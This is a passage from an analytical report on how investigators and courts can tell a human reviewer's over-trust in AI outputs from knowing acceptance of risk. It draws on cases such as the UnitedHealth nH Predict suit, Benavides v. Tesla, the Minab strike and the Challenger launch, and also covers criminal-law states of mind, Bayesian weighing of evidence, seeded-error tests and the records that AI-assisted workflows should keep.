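The court may never decide what the error rate was or who knew it. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract dispute is over whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

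In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict, along with documents on whether it designed the model to supplant physicians' decisions and how it evaluated and disciplined care coordinators. These records could show what managers knew and how much freedom employees had to disagree. The company does not have to produce the model's data or source code, which will make it harder for the patients to measure an error rate themselves.

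The case was still far from a verdict in September, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

### A fault that came to seem normal

Managers can know about a fault and repeatedly sign off on it without believing they are taking a serious risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed.

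Engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol first found O-ring damage after a flight in 1981, although the design allowed for none. Vaughan found that each time damage appeared, they treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, formally accepted the risk and launched again. Each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis. They then judged new damage against what earlier flights had survived rather than against the original design.

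Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The archives persuaded her that managers had largely followed the safety rules, though she had first suspected them of knowingly breaking the rules to keep to the launch schedule. NASA formally waived its requirement for a working backup seal in 1983. In 1985 it formally restricted launches because of the joint, then waived the restriction before every later flight, including Challenger's. She thought schedule pressure mattered because it shaped what people came to regard as normal, but she found no conscious decision to trade the crew's safety for an earlier launch.

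These managers knew that hot gas was damaging the seals, and they had accepted the risk on paper. But if Vaughan is right, most of them no longer thought the damage might destroy the shuttle. Their successive signatures are therefore weaker evidence of a deliberate gamble than they seem.

Her account is less convincing for people who heard a direct warning. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his managers that the joint could cause a catastrophe. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued against flying in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them, knowing that their own specialists considered this launch dangerous.

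Vaughan replies that the engineers' evidence looked weak by the standards everyone in the room was used to. The engineers had concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, some of which were in warm weather. When the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, later included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The managers may have known that they were overruling a warning, but not how strong the case for it was.

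A similar drift could explain why, in B.'s account of Lavender, the checks became shorter as the war went on. It might happen more easily there than at NASA, because NASA's engineers could recover the boosters and measure the damage, whereas an officer who approves a wrong target may never find out. She could then mistake the absence of bad news for evidence that the system works.

### Who absorbs the blame

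When an accident exposes a risk that an institution had accepted, the operator may be the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control over the technology, which protects the technology and its designers.

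One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a control panel light that showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had given them little practice. Elish argues that public accounts of both accidents emphasised the operators' mistakes and neglected the design that had made those mistakes likely.

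Her argument gives investigators a good reason to compare the blame a person receives with the control that person had. But a few famous accidents cannot show how often operators take the blame for others, and sometimes operators do not. The insurance lawsuits are against the companies, not the doctors who signed the denials, and the US military disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike.

Operators with limited control can still know relevant facts. The operator in Tempe had no say in how Uber staffed its cars, but her training had covered the system's limits. Cigna's doctors did not write the list used to reject the claims, but they knew they had not opened the files.

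## What does the law require a court to find about knowledge of risk?

A criminal court usually has to decide what the accused was thinking as well as what they did. The required state of mind depends on the offence, so the same approval can be a serious crime, a lesser one or no crime.

### Four states of mind

Many American states have based parts of their criminal law on the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, which ranks four states of mind. The table applies them to the pharmacist who approved the overdose.

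| State of mind | What the Code requires | A pharmacist who would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting to cause the harm | Approves the overdose to hurt the patient |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the harm is practically certain | Sees that the dose will cause serious harm and approves it to avoid an argument |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Suspects that the dose is wrong and approves it without checking |
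| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when one should have | Never considers that the system could be wrong, though a careful colleague would have |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have acted in the same situation, so an ordinary lapse is not enough.

Over-trust can be negligent but not reckless, because someone who believes an output is right is not consciously disregarding a risk. If the pharmacist's belief was reasonable, for example because the supplier gave her a false error rate, she was not even negligent. The distinction between negligence and recklessness often decides whether there was a crime, since the Code requires at least recklessness when the definition of an offence does not specify a state of mind.

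Knowingly accepting a risk is reckless only if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. A pharmacist who knows that one release in 2,000 is wrong, and skips checks to handle more urgent cases, may have a good justification. The colleague who knew that 10% of outputs were wrong, and skipped a check whose benefit was eight times its cost, would have a much weaker one.

Prosecutors do not always have to distinguish automation bias from deliberate risk acceptance. Under the Code, proof of recklessness also satisfies a requirement of negligence. If an offence requires only negligence, a jury that finds a reviewer should have noticed the risk can convict her without deciding whether she did.

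Civil-law systems such as Germany's instead use the doctrine of *dolus eventualis*, under which a person acts intentionally if they foresee that harm may result and reconcile themselves to it. In German law, someone who foresees the same harm but seriously trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. A pharmacist who knows the overall error rate but is confident about each prescription in front of her might therefore be reckless under the American Code but negligent in Germany.

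### Wilful blindness

Lawyers use the term wilful blindness for suspecting the truth and avoiding confirming it. Under the Code, a person counts as knowing a fact if they were aware of a high probability that it existed, unless they actually believed it did not. This exception protects people who over-trust a system, even if their belief is foolish.

The rule is hard to apply to a single AI output, because even a 10% chance of an error is not a high probability in the ordinary sense. It is easier to apply to managers who suspect that a system's error rate is far above the supplier's figure and do not open the test report. They may be aware of a high probability that the error rate is that high, but not of a high probability that any particular patient will receive the wrong dose.

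### War crimes and honest mistakes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a higher standard. Unless another rule applies, Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause the harm or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". To be guilty of attacking civilians, they must also know that their targets are civilians.

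Coco concludes that over-trust in a machine will usually rule out the required knowledge. An operator who believes a machine's identification of a car as a military vehicle does not know that the car is civilian. The belief has to be honest but need not be reasonable, although a court may treat an absurd belief as a sign that the accused is lying.

Lawyers disagree about whether an operator who knew that the machine might be wrong had the state of mind required for a crime. In 2009 ICC judges in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, held that the accused must have been close to certain of the consequence, which excludes *dolus eventualis* (foreseeing a possible consequence and accepting it). But the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting people in war, counts recklessness as a form of wilfulness, and the United Nations tribunal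 for the former Yugoslavia followed this broader definition.

Which view is right could decide the case of an officer who used Lavender knowing that one marked person in ten had no affiliation with Hamas. She might have been reckless about each target, but she would have been far from certain that any particular one was a civilian. Coco describes a proposal to treat wilful blindness as knowledge in such cases, but found no ICC ruling that had adopted it. Even if a court did adopt it, the officer might still have lacked the intent to attack civilians.

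Coco also considers what would have followed if the Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado had hit a civilian aircraft instead. He reasons that a crew who sincerely believed they were firing at a missile would have lacked the knowledge that Article 30 requires. They could be convicted of an offence based on negligence only if a reasonable crew would have doubted the system's output, which would be hard to show for poorly trained people with a minute to decide. Coco still suggests that lawmakers consider such an offence, or one that requires no guilty mind, with lower sentences, to encourage operators to take more care.

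Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that the law should concentrate on the operator. Kevin Jon Heller argues that soldiers' honest mistakes already go unpunished, so autonomous weapons create a problem only if they widen this accountability gap. Bo replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that human and machine errors are often too closely linked to compare. Programmers, data labellers and commanders all influence what the operator sees. A court that looks only at the last person to approve a strike may turn that person into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over.

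Bo expects courts to put more weight on whether people knew or could foresee the risks of using these systems. The law would then cover more cases of risk acceptance, but the ICC would have to interpret Article 30 more broadly than the judges did in Bemba's case. Courts would also need to decide which risks are too high, and Bo notes that states have not agreed on a tolerable error rate. As of 2025, there had been no prosecutions for war crimes committed with AI targeting systems, so these questions remained untested.

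A state can breach its duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, which arose in the Kabul case, even if no one had a guilty mind. For example, its staff might trust an old database too much without realising that civilians are in danger. The duty appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but lawyers widely regard the duty as binding on all states.

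### Two readings of the Minab strike

Lawyers who have analysed the strike on the Minab school largely agree that the United States failed to verify the target properly, but they disagree about what that failure shows about the people involved.

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, although it is not itself a war crime. Recent satellite images of the school showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. Bo considers the result so foreseeable that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

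Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reaches a different conclusion from similar facts. It finds no sign that anyone in the targeting chain knew the building was a school, so it concludes that a mistake caused by old database entries falls well short of the intent the Rome Statute requires, and that even gross negligence would not be enough.

The main question is how far carelessness can prove that someone knew of a risk. Bo's inference is strong if the staff looked at the recent images. If they looked only at the database, the painted walls show what a check would have revealed, but they don't show that anyone knew of the danger. Hindsight may also make the danger seem more obvious than it was.

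CNN later reported that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, which makes recklessness more plausible. Just Security had argued that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible, on the assumption that nobody had specifically warned them about the misclassification. Warnings that the data was old are less specific than that. The commanders could therefore have been reckless without meeting the standard in Bemba's case, which would require them to have been nearly certain of hitting a civilian building.

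Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, write that relying on data known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard, not a genuine accident. They cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said in a documentary that colleagues had routinely warned senior staff about records that had gone years without review. Internal rules required a check every three to five years, but the analyst said leaders considered the existing maintenance acceptable. If so, this is evidence that leaders at the agency accepted the risk, though commanders elsewhere may not have.

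Just Security suggests that dereliction of duty under American military law is a more realistic charge for individuals. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The charge could cover both an officer who trusted the database too much and one who knew that it was out of date. But it applies only to service members, so it would not cover a civilian analyst.

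### The Tempe plea

The prosecution of the test operator in Tempe ended without a trial, so no jury decided whether she had trusted the car or knowingly taken a risk. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the original charge carried at least a year in prison, and that her conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

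The lighter offence requires the more blameworthy state of mind. Justia's *Arizona Revised Statutes § 13-1201* (2023) defines endangerment as "recklessly" exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The operator therefore formally admitted recklessness, although the original charge required only negligence. People accept plea bargains for many reasons, including a shorter sentence, so her plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking in the car.

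### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida civil case went to trial and produced much more evidence about what the driver and the manufacturer knew. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

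The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what McGee believed before the crash. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for stopping at signs. But he also thought that, with Autopilot on, it would stop for a parked car. He seems to have known he was taking a risk but to have underestimated it.

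The car's records show that in three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned it on again. On the final trip he had already had one strikeout. About a minute before the crash, he pressed the accelerator to exceed Autopilot's speed limit, and the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. These records are good evidence that he knew he was misusing the system, but they do not prove that he read the message or stopped believing that the car would avoid a collision.

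The same records counted against Tesla, because the company had logged McGee's misuse without significantly restricting his access to Autopilot. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted with reckless disregard for human life. The jury could therefore consider punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Bloom noted that after a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended restricting systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had not done so, although an expert for the plaintiffs said it had the technology.

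In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The company has to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Florida law allows punitive damages for either intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The jury instructions, quoted by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), required actual knowledge of a high probability of injury for intentional misconduct and "conscious disregard or indifference" for gross negligence. The award alone therefore does not show that the jury thought Tesla knew injuries were likely.

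The two sides also disputed the crash data. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had prevented the Florida Highway Patrol from obtaining the Autopilot data. Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs introduced recovered data at trial, after an extraction that Tesla's lawyers challenged. The car had detected the parked vehicle and a pedestrian but had not sounded a warning or used its emergency brakes. Without that evidence, a court might have considered only that the driver looked away, and missed the system's failure to react.

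Tesla blamed the driver and asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. Bloom refused in February, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case is now before a federal appeals court. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026) urged that court to vacate the verdict, arguing that manufacturers should have no duty to adopt non-standard safety features.

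### How courts prove knowledge

Defendants rarely admit that they knew about a risk, so courts infer their knowledge from the warnings they received, their training and earlier incidents. The inference is stronger when a warning closely matches what went wrong. For example, the NTSB's recommendation to Tesla concerned the use of Autopilot in unsuitable conditions, which was one of the plaintiffs' complaints about the Key Largo crash. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" would have been much weaker evidence.

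Courts also need different amounts of proof for different purposes. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that an operator knew about a risk, that is enough for an ordinary civil claim, which requires only that something is more likely than not, but not for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Florida's standard for punitive damages, "clear and convincing evidence", lies between the two. A safety board can name overreliance as a probable cause on evidence that would not convict anyone, so the board's finding and an acquittal can both be sound.

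### The incentive not to know

If knowing about a danger increases liability, people may prefer not to find out. Suppose a hospital suspects that its prescription system misses more overdoses than the supplier promised. If an audit confirms this, the hospital has to either pay for a remedy or continue with the risk on record, and a lawyer could later use that record to seek punitive damages. Without an audit, the lawyer may be able to show only that the hospital should have known about the risk.

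The Tesla cases suggest this concern is realistic. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court blocked a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, *Tesla v. Banner*, because the record did not show that Tesla knew or should have known that its features were likely to cause death or serious injury. Bloom distinguished that decision partly because the plaintiffs in her case had evidence of Tesla's knowledge. According to Particle.news' *Miami Jury Hears Tesla Autopilot Spotted Parked SUV but Did Not Brake*, a digest of trial coverage, a Tesla engineer conceded that the company had kept no records of Autopilot-related crashes until March 2018, three years after launch. A company can thus sell a system for years without collecting the evidence that would reveal its dangers, though the lack of records does not show that Tesla was trying to avoid liability.

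The law partly offsets this incentive. Negligence covers risks that people should have known about, and wilful blindness covers some people who deliberately avoid finding out. One claim against Tesla was for a defective design under strict liability, which can make a manufacturer pay compensation even if it did not know about the defect.

A duty to test and monitor goes further, because failing to find out about a risk is itself a breach. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders who use AI to select targets must check the system's reliability as well as the target, as part of their duty to take feasible precautions. Bo makes a similar point about software such as Maven, which lets planners choose the data it uses and can flag old information. On this view, failing to set up the software properly is a breach even if nobody noticed that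 the data was old.

Such a duty has to fall on people who can carry it out. The pharmacist cannot measure the error rate from her own shifts, because wrong releases are too rare and she might not recognise one. The hospital can have specialists re-check a large random sample of releases and repeat the check whenever the supplier changes the software.

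## Which evidence favours one explanation over the other?

A finding helps to explain an approval only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another. The word "approved" in the pharmacist's log doesn't help investigators, because it would be there under any explanation. A training certificate helps little if everyone in the department has one.

Investigators first have to define the explanations so that they can compare them. Under British guidance on forensic evidence, *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, experts weigh their findings against at least one pair of mutually exclusive propositions. Over-trust and risk acceptance overlap as people usually describe them, but narrower definitions can separate them for a single approval:

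- If she could not have checked, she relied on the system under constraint.
- If she could have checked and had roughly the true risk in mind, she accepted it.
- If she thought the risk was much smaller because someone had given her a false figure, she was misinformed.
- If she thought it was much smaller despite having good information, she over-trusted the system.

### Five questions for each person

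Investigators should answer the following questions separately for the pharmacist, her supervisor, the managers who bought the system and anyone else who influenced the approval.

1. What error rate did this person know? Investigators need the figure itself, which outputs it covered, and evidence of when it reached this person and who sent it. If the managers had an accurate rate and the pharmacist had only "98% accurate", the trail will show where the information stopped.
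2. What could this person see that suggested an error? The investigators should recreate the screen as it was and count how often the same warning sign appeared on correct outputs.
3. Could this person have checked? A colleague can try to do the check with the same login, the same queue and the same time limit. An override button does not settle the question if a supervisor disciplined people for using it.
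4. What did this person do on similar cases? Useful comparisons include dangerous and harmless drugs, busy and quiet hours, and the days before and after she caught an error.
5. Did anyone record a decision to proceed? The record may be a signed acceptance, but it may also be an email, a rota or a refused request for more staff.

| Finding | Over-trust | Knowing acceptance | Constraint | Misinformation |
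|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | She had an accurate rate but did not apply it | She had an accurate rate and understood it | She may or may not have known it | She had a false or misleading rate and believed it |
| Warning signs | She missed them or explained them away | She noticed them and went on | She may have noticed but could not follow them up | Someone had told her they did not matter, or she thought errors too rare to look for them |
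| Possibility of a check | She could have checked but saw no need | She could have checked and knew it | She lacked time, access or authority | She could have checked, but the false rate made it seem pointless |
| Similar cases | She seldom checked, even when the stakes were high | She checked more when the stakes were high, or had a settled policy of not checking | She checked when she had the time or access | She checked about as often as the false rate justified |
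| Recorded decision | None, or a note expressing confidence | A note that mentions the risk and the reason for going ahead | Complaints, or requests for time or access | Documents that repeat the false rate |

Many of these predictions overlap, so no row is decisive on its own. Comparisons within one person's work are often the most useful. If the pharmacist skipped checks as often on quiet nights as on busy ones, lack of time is a poor explanation. If she began checking regularly after she caught one bad release, she had probably underestimated the risk until then.

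Organisations can ask some of these questions before an accident. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers guiding questions for complying with the European Union's AI Act, including whether overseers know about the risks of automation bias, how they receive alerts and whether they can override outputs. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, lists automation bias, workload, incomplete information and badly placed approval steps as factors that can weaken human review. Investigators have to add knowing acceptance of risk to that list, since a reviewer with good information and plenty of time can still decide not to check.

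### Combining the findings

Findings often point in different directions, and odds are a way to combine them. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, give the rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds compare how probable two explanations are before and after considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

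A hypothetical reviewer left fuller records than the pharmacist did. She had opened the system's error-rate report in the week of the incident. In routine tests, she had missed most of the errors planted in the system's outputs and rated those outputs as certainly right. She had also written that she would skip a check to meet a deadline. The percentages below are invented.

| Finding | Probability if she knowingly accepted the risk | Probability if she over-trusted | Likelihood ratio |
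|---|---:|---:|---|
| Opened the error-rate report that week | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 for acceptance |
| Missed most seeded errors while certain | 10% | 50% | 5 to 1 for over-trust |
| Wrote that she would skip a check | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 for acceptance |

If the investigators start with even odds and treat the findings as independent, the odds of acceptance over over-trust are

1 × 4 × 1/5 × 6 = 4.8

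That is 4.8 to 1, or 4.8 / 5.8, about 83%.

The 83% comes from comparing only two explanations, acceptance and over-trust. We would also expect a note about a deadline from someone who had no time to check. Suppose this third explanation, constraint, was as likely as the other two at the start and explained all three findings as well as acceptance did. The odds of acceptance, constraint and over-trust would then be 4.8 to 4.8 to 1, and the probability of acceptance would fall to 45%. To tell acceptance from constraint, the investigators would need to find out whether she could have moved the deadline.

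The findings are also unlikely to be independent. She may have opened the report because she was about to write the note. If everyone who writes such a note opens the report first, the report adds no evidence once the investigators have the note, and the odds of acceptance fall to 6 × 1/5 = 1.2 to 1, or 55%. Someone who has just read and understood the error rate should be especially unlikely to say they are certain of a wrong output, so opening the report and then failing the tests with certainty may together favour over-trust more strongly than the separate ratios suggest.

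Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, recommends judging such findings together rather than one by one, and warns against counting the same evidence more than once. A Bayesian network can help with a complicated case. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) describes it as a diagram of the hypotheses and evidence, with arrows showing where one item's probability depends on another's. Software can then work out how each new finding changes the odds. But the network needs probabilities that nobody has measured for most workplaces.

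A missing record is usually weaker evidence than an existing one. On the invented figures, finding the note favours acceptance by 6 to 1, while not finding one favours over-trust by only about 1.4 to 1 (95 to 70), because most people who accept a risk don't write it down.

Starting with even odds is also a choice, which Lazic considers appropriate in many cases. It would be a poor choice in a department where nearly everyone knowingly skips the check. He also says each side should offer a substantive explanation of its own. A hospital that says only "this was not our policy" gives investigators nothing to compare with the evidence.

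The odds can also obscure a case in which both explanations are partly right. The reviewer may have known that 2% of outputs were wrong and skipped the second check because she was sure she would spot a bad one at a glance. Both her note and the certainty she showed in the tests would then be sincere. She would have knowingly accepted the risk of relying on a single check, but underestimated it because she trusted herself and the system too much. If investigators chose only one category, they would miss part of the explanation, and the hospital would probably leave part of the problem unfixed.

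### Seeded errors

If a workplace has no records of seeded errors from before an accident, investigators can arrange a seeded-error test afterwards. They should ask for a confidence rating with every decision, because a miss alone does not show what the reviewer believed. If she approves a wrong dose and says she is certain it is right, over-trust is more likely. If she says she did not look and it might well be wrong, risk acceptance is more likely. If she catches almost every error when given ten minutes per decision, but not at her usual pace, the problem was probably lack of time.

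Airports have run such tests on a large scale. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years.

They found that one person's score becomes dependable only after many tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 events per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication, as long as the average officer caught fewer than 90% of the fake threats. For a reliability of 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for an individual, the average requirement was 214 events.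 If a hospital seeded errors at the airport's rate of 2.9%, the pharmacist would see about six in a shift of 200 releases and would need 37 shifts to reach 214. An investigator who tries ten seeded errors and sees her miss seven can conclude only that her true miss rate is probably between 35% and 93%.

The airport scores predicted how officers performed when testers carried real prohibited items through security. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of finding the item. But officers caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so the scores overstated how well they detected real items. They also knew the airport was monitoring them.

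One possible reason is that some fake threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 images containing fake threats. Judging by their ratings, about 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A pharmacist might likewise recognise an error planted by a tester because it is cruder than any the system makes.

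Seeding errors at 2.9% would also make wrong releases nearly 60 times as common in the test as in the pharmacy's normal work, and people are better at finding things that turn up often. A good score therefore does not prove that she would have caught a rare error. It does not rule out risk acceptance either, because someone who knowingly skips checks on an ordinary night may check everything when she knows investigators are watching. Scores from routine testing before the accident are much better evidence. In both kinds of test, the hospital has to stop the seeded errors before they reach a patient.

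### Replaying the case

A replay adds questions to the blinded re-reads described earlier. As soon as a colleague has made her decision on the original case, the investigators ask how likely she thought an error was, what she had seen and whether she had considered checking.

Suppose 14 of 20 colleagues approve the overdose, 11 because they think it is almost certainly right and three despite having doubts. The investigators could then start with odds of 11 to 3 for over-trust instead of even odds. With the same three findings as before, the odds for acceptance would be about 1.3 to 1 (a probability of 57%) instead of 4.8 to 1. These starting odds are reasonable only if the colleagues had the same information as the original reviewer. If she had read the error-rate report and they had not, their beliefs are a poor guide to hers.

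The colleagues have to work through the case themselves, because pharmacists who say "I would have caught that" may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes experiments by Latané and Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. New participants who heard the experiments described all predicted that other witnesses would make no difference to them or anyone else.

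A replay is hard to repeat with the same people, because anyone who finds a planted overdose will look harder for the next one. It also cannot reproduce everything about the original night, such as a ringing telephone or a patient in pain. Even a perfect replay would show only what most colleagues believed, and the original reviewer might have been an exception.

### Comparing decisions before and after a warning

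If the hospital warned staff about the system, investigators can compare what staff did before and after the warning. Staff who over-trusted the system should check more once they understand the warning, as should those who relied on an error rate that the warning corrected. Staff who already knew and accepted the risk have less reason to change, and those without the time or access to check cannot change much.

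Suppose the pharmacist opened the patient's file for 4% of releases before the warning and 30% afterwards. On a ward where staff did not receive the warning, the share rose from 4% to 14% over the same period, perhaps because they had heard about the accident. If the two wards were otherwise alike, the warning would account for about 16 of the 26 percentage points.

Investigators can compare how an operator checked the AI's output before and after she was warned about its errors. If she started checking more after the warning, that would suggest she had underestimated the risk, but she might also have known about it all along and started checking because she now feared blame. If she did not change, she may have accepted the risk, lacked the time to act on the warning, or never read it. The comparison is more useful if the warning came before the accident, when nobody was yet looking for someone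 to blame.

### How far to believe people about their own reasons

A reviewer can be honest and still be wrong about why she approved the output, so asking her may not reveal the reason, even though it seems the most direct approach.

In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson report, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

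Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their decisions with a plausible theory rather than a memory of what happened in their minds. In another study, participants read a file about a woman, judged her in several ways and said how each fact about her had influenced them. Other people saw only short descriptions of those facts and guessed how each would influence the judgments. The two groups gave very similar answers, whether or not the answers were right. If any outsider would have guessed a pharmacist's explanation, it may be no better evidence than the outsider's guess.

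People can also give reasons for a choice they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% including those they mentioned afterwards.

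Participants explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real choices, according to raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that later interviews had ruled out that participants had noticed the swap but been afraid to say so. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a confident, detailed account is true.

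These experiments don't show how often professionals would be wrong about why they made an important decision. Judging stockings or faces has few consequences, and Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about their reasons. They also found that people describe their reasons more accurately when their training specifies how to decide, as with clinicians and stockbrokers, but they think such people may just be reciting the rules. A pharmacist who says "I compare the dose with the patient's weight" may be repeating what she learned in training, even if she didn't do it that night.

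They are more optimistic about testimony on what people were paying attention to and what they intended, which people usually know more about than an observer does. This helps because the difference between over-trust and acceptance depends more on what a person believed than on what caused the belief. Investigators should therefore ask what error rate she had in mind, whether she noticed the blank weight field and whether she had planned to come back to it, before they ask why she approved the dose. They should still check her answers against the logs, because people can misremember what was on the screen.

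Memories of past beliefs can also shift. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. The essays changed some of the writers' minds, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, these people reported their new opinion. Similarly, a pharmacist who distrusts the system after an overdose may sincerely recall that she always had doubts, and so admit to knowingly accepting a risk when she had not.

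Investigators should interview people early, before showing them the logs or telling them what colleagues have said, because accounts tend to become less accurate over time as people forget what influenced them and fill the gaps with whatever seems likely.

### Who benefits from each account

Some people also have reasons not to be fully honest. "I trusted the system" is usually the safer account for an operator, because it suggests negligence at worst and shifts some of the blame to the supplier. Suppose 90% of people who over-trusted a system would say this, as would 70% of those who knowingly took a risk. The statement would favour over-trust by only 1.3 to 1. An admission such as "I knew that it missed some and I went ahead" is stronger evidence because it exposes the operator to more blame, although an operator whose managers had approved the practice might offer it willingly.

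An institution may prefer to blame "human error" because that explanation doesn't call its purchasing, staffing or policies into question and suggests a cheap remedy such as retraining. A supplier can point to an instruction in the manual to verify every output. Investigators should ask both for documents from before the accident. For example, if a hospital says it expected staff to check every release fully, its rota should have left enough time for those checks.

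## What must an AI-assisted workflow record?

The best evidence of what a reviewer knew is usually a record made at the time of the decision, before anyone knew the outcome. Most AI logs are also made at the time, but they describe the software, giving its input, its output and a timestamp. They help investigators work out what happened, but seldom why the reviewer approved the output.

### Which records separate the explanations

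The table lists the records a workflow like the hospital pharmacy's should keep. Several only help investigators reconstruct events, but these are needed too, because investigators cannot judge what the pharmacist knew without knowing what was on her screen.

| Record | Question it answers | Does it separate over-trust from risk acceptance? |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model and of its data | Which system produced the output, and from what information? | No, it only reconstructs events |
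| Output as displayed, with any confidence score and warnings | What could she see? | No, it only reconstructs events |
| Evidence opened and time spent | Did she look at anything else? | No, it only reconstructs events |
| Her own judgement before she saw the output, where the workflow asks for one | Did the output change her mind? | Partly: it can show that she disagreed, but not why she gave way |
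| Overrides and dismissed warnings, with the person's identity | Who went past which warning? | Partly: dismissing one specific warning suggests knowledge |
| Workload, time limits and access rights | Could she have checked? | No, but it identifies reliance under constraint |
| Error rate communicated to staff, with the date and wording | What figure did she receive? | Partly: it shows whether she had the information to accept the risk |
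| Near misses and seeded errors | Had she seen the system fail, and was she still catching errors? | Partly, especially with confidence ratings |
| Sampled estimates | How likely did she think an error was? | Yes, if she answered honestly |
| Risk-acceptance entry | Who accepted which risk, and on what figures? | Yes, for whoever signed it |

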